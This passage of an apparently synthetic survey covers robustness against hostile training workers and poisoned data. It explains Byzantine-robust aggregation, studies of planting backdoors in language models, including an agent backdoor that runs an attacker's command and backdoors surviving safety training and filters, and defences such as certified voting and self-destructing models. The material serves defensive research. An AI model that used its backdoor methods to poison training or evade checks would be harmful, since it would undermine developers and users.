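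Krum and the median can go wrong even when every worker is honest. If the reports split almost evenly between +1 and −1, their average is about 0, but with an odd number of workers both rules return +1 or −1. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With Krum or the median, the classifier learned only the two most common digits, which limited its accuracy to about 75%. They warn that language tasks often produce similarly lopsided gradients.

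### Small deviations and worker momentum

An attacker can send values less conspicuous than −50. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) reported that limited changes to many parameters evaded all the defences of the time. Honest gradients vary because each worker computes them from a small random batch, so a hostile gradient within that normal range looks like an honest one.

Suppose five honest workers report 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two hostile ones both report 0.6. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. That does little harm in one round, but honest errors vary in direction and largely cancel over time, while the hostile workers can push the same way in every round.

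Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. On some strongly convex problems, such a rule leaves an expected error of at least order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long training continues. The term $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest worker's gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves.

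Their answer is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of honest reports to less than a tenth. The honest reports in the example would then lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. A hostile report of 0.6 would stand out, and one at the edge of the new range would shift the median by only about 0.05.

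The server combines these running averages by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far any worker can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

If $v = 1.0$ and the clipping radius $\tau$ is 0.5, the report of −50 counts as 0.5, and the five original reports combine to 0.9. No worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$, which is 0.1 here. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of workers, as with the median.

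| Rule | Hostile share tolerated | Server's work per round | What the server must set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | None | Proportional to $n$ | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | Below 1/2 | About proportional to $n$ | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | Below 1/2, up to the share trimmed | About proportional to $n$ | Share to trim |
| Krum | $f < (n-2)/2$ | Proportional to $n^2$ | $f$ |
| Centred clipping | Up to 10% proved | Proportional to $n$ | Clipping radius |

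With momentum and a suitable combining rule, the error shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided all workers draw from the same data. The proof holds only when at most 10% of workers are hostile, but Karimireddy and colleagues expect a better analysis to raise that limit. Centred clipping did best in almost all of their tests on CIFAR10. These tests used 25 workers, with 5 or 11 of them hostile depending on the attack.

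Momentum relies on workers keeping the same identity across rounds. If different workers can be hostile in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, so someone has to register participants and stop them from returning under new names. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls momentum the leading approach but notes that after a hostile worker turns honest, its running average still contains its earlier false gradients.

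### When workers hold different data

Hospitals have different patients and phone owners type different things, so gradients from honest workers differ even without random noise. Averaging over time doesn't remove these differences, so the server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest worker with unusual data.

Suppose five workers report 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and one of them is hostile. If the hostile worker sent the 0, the average of the honest reports is 1.25. If they sent the 2, it is 0.75. The reports are identical in both cases, so any number the server chooses will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. If the lowest and highest reports were −9 and 11 instead, the unavoidable error would be 2.5.

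Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be a limit on the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are problems on which its final weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\geq\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

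where $f$ is the honest workers' average loss and $c$ is a constant. At a true minimum the left-hand side would be zero. More rounds of training don't help.

The bound disappears if one set of weights is optimal for every honest worker. Very large models can come close to this because they have enough weights to fit everyone's data. The honest workers' gradients then become more similar as training goes on, which makes attackers easier to spot.

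Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that different data also reduce the number of hostile workers that any algorithm can tolerate. They let the average squared difference between honest gradients be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, so that it can grow with the gradient itself. No algorithm can then offer a guarantee unless

$$\frac{\text{hostile workers}}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

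With $B^2 = 1$, the limit is one third instead of one half. Below the limit, the smallest error an algorithm can guarantee is proportional to $G^2 f/(n - (2+B^2)f)$, where $f$ is the number of hostile workers. With 100 workers and $B^2 = 1$, going from 10 hostile workers to 30 multiplies this error by 21.

Some rules do far worse than these limits require. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues gave each honest worker different MNIST digits and had 5 of 25 workers simply copy one honest worker, so that its data counted too heavily. Accuracy under this attack was:

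| Rule | Same data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Krum and the median did much worse than no defence, because they discarded reports from honest workers with rare data. Bucketing randomly sorts the reports into small groups, here pairs, and averages each group before applying the rule. Pairing halves the variance but can double the share of hostile inputs, since one bad report corrupts its pair's average. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing these methods, includes bucketing and three other preparatory steps, among them nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each report with an average of those closest to it.

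### When poisoned data are as harmful as false gradients

Data poisoning gives an attacker less direct control than false gradients do, but Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, identified a setting in which it is just as powerful. In personalised federated learning, each user $i$ has their own model $\theta_i$, and a penalty $R$ keeps it close to a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

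$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_i(\theta_i, D_i) + R(\rho, \theta_i) \Big]$$

where $D_i$ is the user's data. Suppose a hostile user wants the shared model to end up at some target. They can achieve this with a converging sequence of false gradients if and only if, for any margin of error, some dataset would bring the shared model within that margin of the target.

The theorem requires each user's loss to be convex, the learning rate to be constant, and $R$ to be one of a few standard distance penalties. It also requires that a user who supplies enough honest data end up with the model they prefer, whatever others do. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition, but deep networks generally don't, partly because swapping neurons gives different weights that compute the same function. However, the theory essentially covers a network in which only the last layer is trainable. The theory concerns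 what a poisoner can achieve with unlimited data, so limiting each user's contribution could still help.

Because of this equivalence, the impossibility results also apply to poisoning. With $F$ hostile users out of $n$, no algorithm can keep the shared model's distance from the honest average below $F/(n-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest users. For one hostile user in five, that factor is one quarter, as in the example with reports of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The limit holds for any algorithm, so filtering the training data cannot remove it when honest users disagree.

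### Language models trained on untrusted machines

Researchers developed most of these rules on small image classifiers and have only recently tested them on language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights, using a trimmed mean. The most damaging attack tested lowered accuracy by about 1% on a sentiment task and 7–8% on two other language tasks. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) extends the problem to LoRA, where hostile participants can tamper only with the small set of weights being trained.

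Much larger models have come from open training runs that anyone with suitable hardware could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with contributions from at least 70 participants. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text.

Covenant-72B's defence is mainly to check updates before combining them. A validator applies a participant's update, measures how much the loss changes on a small batch of data, and keeps a ranking of participants from round to round. It also compares the improvement on a participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps catch participants who copy others' work. The system scales the selected updates relative to their median length and takes a plain average of at most 20.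 On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round and 17 contributed.

The scaling prevents one enormous update from dominating, and the ranking uses information from earlier rounds, which Krum and the median do not. But the main text describes no test under attack, and a plain average offers little protection against small, steady deviations that pass the checks. A loss score could also miss a backdoor, which need not affect the loss on ordinary text. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

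Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight high-end graphics processors, enough to hold the whole model. Systems for smaller machines instead split the model's layers between workers, which is called pipeline parallelism. *Agora* (2026) reports an open run of this kind, in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics processors, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days.

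In a pipeline, a worker passes its layers' outputs to the next and receives gradients back, so a false value corrupts everything downstream before the server has any gradients to combine. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* called work on decentralised training of large language models with Byzantine nodes "non-existent".

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier machines between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the values that pass through it and flags workers whose values differ too much from that average. In a test with a 0.6-billion-weight model and 128 workers, a quarter of the workers were hostile and sent random outputs, which raised the final loss from 3.82 to 7.78. The typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell from 1 in 46 to about 1 in 2,400. With the verifiers in place, the loss under the same attack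 was 3.83.

Detection was less reliable when hostile workers mixed several kinds of attack. When three of every eight workers were hostile, the verifiers caught 92% of them, but about one in six of the workers they flagged were honest. When 176 workers trained a 4-billion-weight model, the verifiers caught 69% of the hostile ones, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. They missed some attacks entirely, such as flipping the signs of some gradient values, which raised the smaller model's loss to between 3.94 and 3.99.

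The method requires more trust than the combining rules do. The verifiers and the workers that run the first and last layers must be honest throughout, and every worker must be honest during an initial warm-up, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. All the attacks tested were attempts to disrupt training, so the low final losses are weak evidence about whether a hostile worker could plant a backdoor.

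## Training on data that may be poisoned

A developer who runs all of the training doesn't have to worry about hostile workers, but attackers may still have poisoned the data. Web text, product reviews and user feedback all come from strangers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can add training data to some systems just by creating a user account.

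### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

The attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples $D_p$, and the developer trains on these together with the clean data $D_c$:

$$\max_{D_p} \; F\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $F$ measures the attacker's success, such as the trained model's error rate or how often it shows a planted behaviour. The roles are reversed from harmful fine-tuning, because the developer's training is the inner loop.

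Suppose the model is a single number that minimises the total squared distance to the training values, which makes it their average. If 99 clean values average 0 and an attacker adds one value $z$, the trained model is $z/100$. To make it 10, the attacker needs $z = 1{,}000$. With 999 clean values that also average 0, the attacker would need $z = 10{,}000$, because the additional clean values pull the average further towards 0.

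*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) solved this kind of problem for a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, so implicit differentiation shows how the trained classifier changes when one training point moves. In the paper's example runs, the classifier was trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, and one poisoned image raised its error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, which is unrealistic but gives a worst case.

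Implicit differentiation and unrolling are both poorly suited to long neural-network training runs, so in most of the language-model experiments below, the attacker writes examples that pair a trigger with a behaviour instead of solving the bilevel problem. The attacker relies on the model to learn the connection during ordinary training.

The aim of some attacks has also changed, from raising the overall error to planting a backdoor. A developer would probably notice the rise in error that Biggio and colleagues sought, but a measure of overall quality can miss a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies the older kind of harm in language models, the loss of quality on clean text as the poisoned share of the data grows, and finds that sensitivity depends on both model size and training progress.

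### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data the attacker controls, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could plant. If an attack's success depended on this share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pre-training poisoning experiments up to that time. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.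 These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each setup, for 72 models in all.

They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded. One hundred documents failed at every size, and 250 succeeded at every size. The approximate results for 250 documents, from the charts that Anthropic published with the study, were:

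| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 13-billion-weight model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the attack worked at least as well on it. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all four model sizes largely overlapped throughout training.

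This is likely because clean text doesn't contain the trigger. In the averaging example, every clean value counteracts the poison, but a clean web page gives the model no evidence about what should follow a phrase it doesn't contain. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples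 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Over the same range of dataset sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German at least 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set, since someone who can place one page can make it longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attackers could feasibly do this through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites, and introduces a method for estimating how much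 planted content survives web crawling and data curation.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and all later training used clean data.

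They gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A kind of file path found in ordinary requests | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 50.9% of single attempts with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. Results also varied a lot between seeds. For the mid-sized model with the file path, the three runs ranged from 24% to 84%.

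When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 250 documents, they recorded no successes at any model size. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time on the largest model, but with 50,000 documents it succeeded only 0.8% of the time, so these single runs are too noisy to locate a threshold. The figure of 250 therefore applies to attacks that produce gibberish, measured directly after pre-training. An attacker who wants a complex action to survive the rest of training probably needs far more documents. Neither study found that scale protects models. Larger models were no safer when the number of poisoned documents was held constant, and they were more vulnerable when the share was held constant.

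Some backdoors depend on scale in less predictable ways. Earlier work had reported that a backdoor carrying over from one language to another worked nearly perfectly in larger models, but it failed completely when Li and colleagues tested it in models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pre-training only matters if it survives the instruction and safety training that follows. Experiments have given opposite answers.

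Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German when a prompt contained a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia and greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't be sure of including examples that oppose it. Hu and colleagues instead used general-purpose training in three stages, first on instructions, then on preferences for safe answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was as strong after the last stage as after the first.

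The attacker's effort also matters. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares simple triggers with triggers that the attacker optimised with gradients to survive later fine-tuning. An attacker who optimises triggers this way anticipates the developer's training, as the bilevel formulation assumes.

| Later training | Backdoor | Model | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
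| At least 100 English answers to German questions (Souly and colleagues) | Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attack success below 30% |
| 2,000 such answers (Souly and colleagues) | Switch to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Attack success near 0% |
| General instruction, safety and agent training (Hu and colleagues) | Run a command, file-path trigger | 4 billion | Attack success 92.7% |
| Clean-up fine-tuning (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks*) | Simple trigger | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Persistence 0% |
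| Clean-up fine-tuning (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks*) | Optimised trigger | Several sizes | Persistence near 100% |

Training on large amounts of clean data can weaken a backdoor even when the data doesn't target it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero. Clean pre-training also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, but slowly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continued training on trusted data worked well in one set of tests but does not protect against every attack. It also reports that clean examples in the prompt helped against some attacks.

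Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the developer inspects the data and the model. This helps little if the inspection finds nothing. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on capability tests, and the finished agents never produced the malicious command on the 300 ordinary requests in one of those tests. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, since the agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger was.

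### Filtering the data

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts poisoning defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The simplest defence deletes unusual-looking examples before training. Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how much damage an attacker can still do to a classifier trained on data filtered this way.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of examples that the filter accepts, such as all points within a fixed distance of their class's centre. The developer has $n$ clean examples, and the attacker may add $\epsilon n$ more. For any weights $\theta$, define

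$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The second term assumes that the attacker puts every poisoned example at the worst point the filter allows. Training picks the weights with the lowest combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so this combined loss is at most $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone is also at most $U(\theta)$. Minimising $U$ therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from any attack of that size. The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the training loss and that the filter doesn't delete important clean examples.

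Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and classifying the Dogfish dataset, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack: 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many irrelevant features, so poisoned examples can do more harm without looking unusual.

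A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include the poison. Suppose 100 clean values are centred on 0, the filter removes anything more than 3 from the centre, and the attacker adds 30 values. A filter that knows the true centre accepts nothing above 3. If it uses the average of all the data instead, the attacker can plant values of 3.9, because they raise the average to 0.9 and are then within 3 of it. With 100 planted values, the attacker could use values as high as 6. In the test with 1s and 7s, an attacker with 30% poisoned data exploited this weakness to raise the error to 40%. With 5% or less, the certificate still held up for both image tasks.

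A follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), discusses fitting the filter to trusted data instead. Such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and a developer with enough of it could train on it alone.

For language models, the filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 in Souly and colleagues' largest run were hidden among some 155 million. A filter that caught 90% of them would leave 25, well below the 100 that were too few to work in that study. But if an attacker planted 2,500, the same filter would let 250 through. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be even harder against their attack, because the poison gave a filter few signs to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

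Examples that are harmless alone may also become harmful when combined with clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

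Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of $a$, if the task is listing numbers, and $b$, if the name appears. Every poisoned example has both features, so the data show only that $a + b$ is high, and training tends to assign most of that sum to $a$. Clean examples have the task without the name, and their answers are not in German, so adding them pushes $a$ to zero and $b$ has to account for the whole tendency. The model then answers in German when a question on another subject mentions the name.

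The effect also occurs without this kind of hidden signal. In an image classifier trained on mislabelled digits that carried a small white patch, adding clean digits to the training data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Diluting poisoned data with clean data, a long-standing reason not to worry about poison, can therefore sometimes help the attacker. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could also approve data that creates a backdoor in the full mixture.

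### Generating poison during training

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping and colleagues proposed adapting adversarial training, which trains image classifiers on attacked images, to defend against poisoned data. At each training step, the developer alters part of the batch so that it would mislead the current network, then trains the network to give correct answers anyway. This is meant to make the network less sensitive to poisoned examples.

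An exact version of the method would rerun all of training for each candidate poison to see its effect. Working from the current weights avoids these reruns but risks horizon overfitting. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the method next to a paper whose title includes the question of whether adversarial training is "really a silver bullet" against poisoning.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a related defence for language models. The developer plants their own backdoor in the instruction data, so that the model learns to treat the attacker's trigger and the developer's similarly, and then trains the combined backdoor away. Poisoning 1% of the data in this way reduced attack success to near zero for every type of trigger tested. Smaller amounts sometimes preserved slightly more accuracy on clean inputs, but did not reliably stop triggers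 based on sentence structure or inserted sentences. Clean-up fine-tuning was less effective against optimised triggers, but the attacks were different, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Limiting the influence of each example

The developer can also cap what any example does to the weights, without trying to decide which examples are bad. The usual method clips each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, averages over the batch of $B$ examples, and adds random noise $\xi_t$:

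$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \left[ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \xi_t \right]$$

This resembles the clipping a server applies to updates from untrusted workers, but here each example's gradient is clipped separately. With $C = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,000, no example can move the weights by more than 0.0001 in a step. Clipping alone does little against a backdoor planted through several hundred documents with normal-sized gradients, so the noise has to mask their combined effect.

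Researchers developed the method to protect privacy, and its guarantee is called differential privacy. In its simplest form, adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $k$ examples change it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose training on clean data would produce a certain bad behaviour with probability 0.1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 250 poisoned examples can raise this to at most 1.2%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, seven examples are enough to raise the limit above 100%, which makes it useless. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, and at 0.01 the noise would probably prevent a language model from learning much.

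An experiment by Souly and colleagues roughly illustrates the trade-off, though it added no noise. They lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, which reduces the effect of every example. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90, less than a fivefold increase for a sixteenfold reduction in the setting. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, includes a variant called DP-InstaHide, which is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee by altering the training data.

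### Proving that poison cannot change an answer

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given result. Differential privacy limits probabilities, whereas the two methods below are meant to prove that a particular prediction stays exactly the same.

Sosnin and colleagues (2024, 2025) track every set of weights that training could reach. Suppose a model has one weight, each batch has ten examples, one of them may be poisoned, gradients are clipped to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step, the poisoned example could have put the weight anywhere in a band 0.02 wide. After 100 steps the band could be 2 wide, unless gradients from the clean examples narrow it. If every weight in the final band produces the same output for an input, no permitted attack can change that output. In a deep network, the developer has to bound the effects of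 uncertain weights through every layer, so the bands tend to become too wide to prove anything.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting instead. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many groups based only on its content, so adding an example doesn't change which groups the others are in. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group using a deterministic procedure, and the classifiers vote on each input.

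Suppose 620 of 1,000 classifiers vote "safe" and 380 vote "unsafe". One inserted example enters one group and can change at most one vote, which would reduce the lead of 240 by two. After 119 insertions, "safe" still wins by at least 501 to 499. After 120, the vote could be tied at 500 to 500. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower number, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive 120 insertions if "safe" has the lower number and 119 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example can move it from one group to another and change two votes. The same lead therefore guarantees the prediction against only about 60 alterations.

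With this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, where a classifier needs much more data to do well, the figure was nine. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by carefully assigning each training example to several classifiers.

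There may be little room for further improvement. According to the lethal dose conjecture, if accurate prediction takes at least $m$ clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ can tolerate is at most proportional to $N/m$. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

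This is a problem for language models, which need enormous amounts of text. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if all of them agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest run 500 ways would leave 520 million tokens for each model. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 26 million weights, instead of 13 billion. Every question would also have to go through all 500 models. Votes are harder to count when the output is free text, because two good answers rarely use the same words.

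*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first certified guarantees against poisoning for generated text. The guarantees cover instruction following, preference training and an agent's choice of tools. They are aimed at poison in the later stages of training, where datasets are much smaller than in pre-training.

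## Learning to adapt quickly and learning to resist adaptation

A developer who releases open weights can't filter an attacker's data and controls only the starting weights. Researchers first worked out how to choose starting weights that let a model learn new tasks from very few examples. An early defence against harmful fine-tuning used the same method with the opposite goal, but resisting adaptation is harder than adapting quickly.

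### Starting weights that learn quickly

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method known as MAML. It trains a model on many small tasks, such as telling several kinds of object apart from a few photographs of each. Each task has some examples to learn from and others to test on. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the training examples, and the outer loop changes the starting weights to lower the copy's loss on the test examples:

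$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the tasks, $\alpha$ is the inner loop's learning rate, and the formula shows a single inner step. The objective includes only the loss after fine-tuning. Finn and colleagues describe the resulting model as easy to fine-tune, because small changes to its weights bring large improvements on a new task.

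*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives an example in which a model's behaviour at release is a poor predictor of how quickly it will adapt to fine-tuning. Each task is to reproduce a sine wave of random height and position from ten of its points. The waves average to zero, so a network trained to fit all of them at once learns to output a flat line. The MAML network also outputs a roughly flat line before fine-tuning, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points it closely matches the whole wave.

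### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell, Finn and colleagues (2023) used the same two loops to make a model hard to adapt to a harmful task while keeping it good at a desired one. They call the method meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC).

The network has a feature extractor with weights $\theta$, which turns text into internal values, and small output layers called heads, which turn those values into predictions. One head is for the desired task, and a simulated attacker uses another for the harmful task. In each round, the training program does the following:

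1. It fine-tunes a copy of the feature extractor and the attacker's head on the harmful task for $K$ steps.
2. After each step, it measures the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful-task examples.
3. It updates the original feature extractor to lower the loss on the desired task and raise the average of the harmful losses.
4. It updates the attacker's starting head and learning rate to lower the harmful losses, and updates the desired task's head as usual.

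If $\theta_k$ are the copy's weights after $k$ steps, the feature extractor's objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{desired}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

The program trains the attacker's head and learning rate because the feature extractor could otherwise learn to defeat a badly configured attacker, while a real attacker would try other settings.

Raising the harmful loss can also fail to stop an attacker when a task has only two possible answers. A classifier that gives the wrong answer 99% probability every time has a high loss of 4.6, but an attacker can make it nearly perfect by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues prevent this with a calibration step. Before measuring the harmful loss, the program finds the linear adjustment of the classifier's outputs that best fits the correct labels. For the classifier that is always wrong, this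 adjustment swaps the labels and the loss falls to 0.01 or less. The adjustment can also set all outputs to zero, which gives each label a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so the calibrated loss never exceeds 0.69. The feature extractor can reach that value only by making its outputs useless for the harmful task.

### The experiment with biographies

Henderson and colleagues judged success by comparison with an attacker who has no pre-trained model. For an attacker with $n$ examples, the advantage of starting from the released weights is

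$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

where $D_n$ is the attacker's dataset, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures they can afford, $M$ measures performance on the harmful task, and $\theta^r$ are random weights. The defence succeeds if this is zero or less. The attacker may still learn the task, but the released model gives them no head start.

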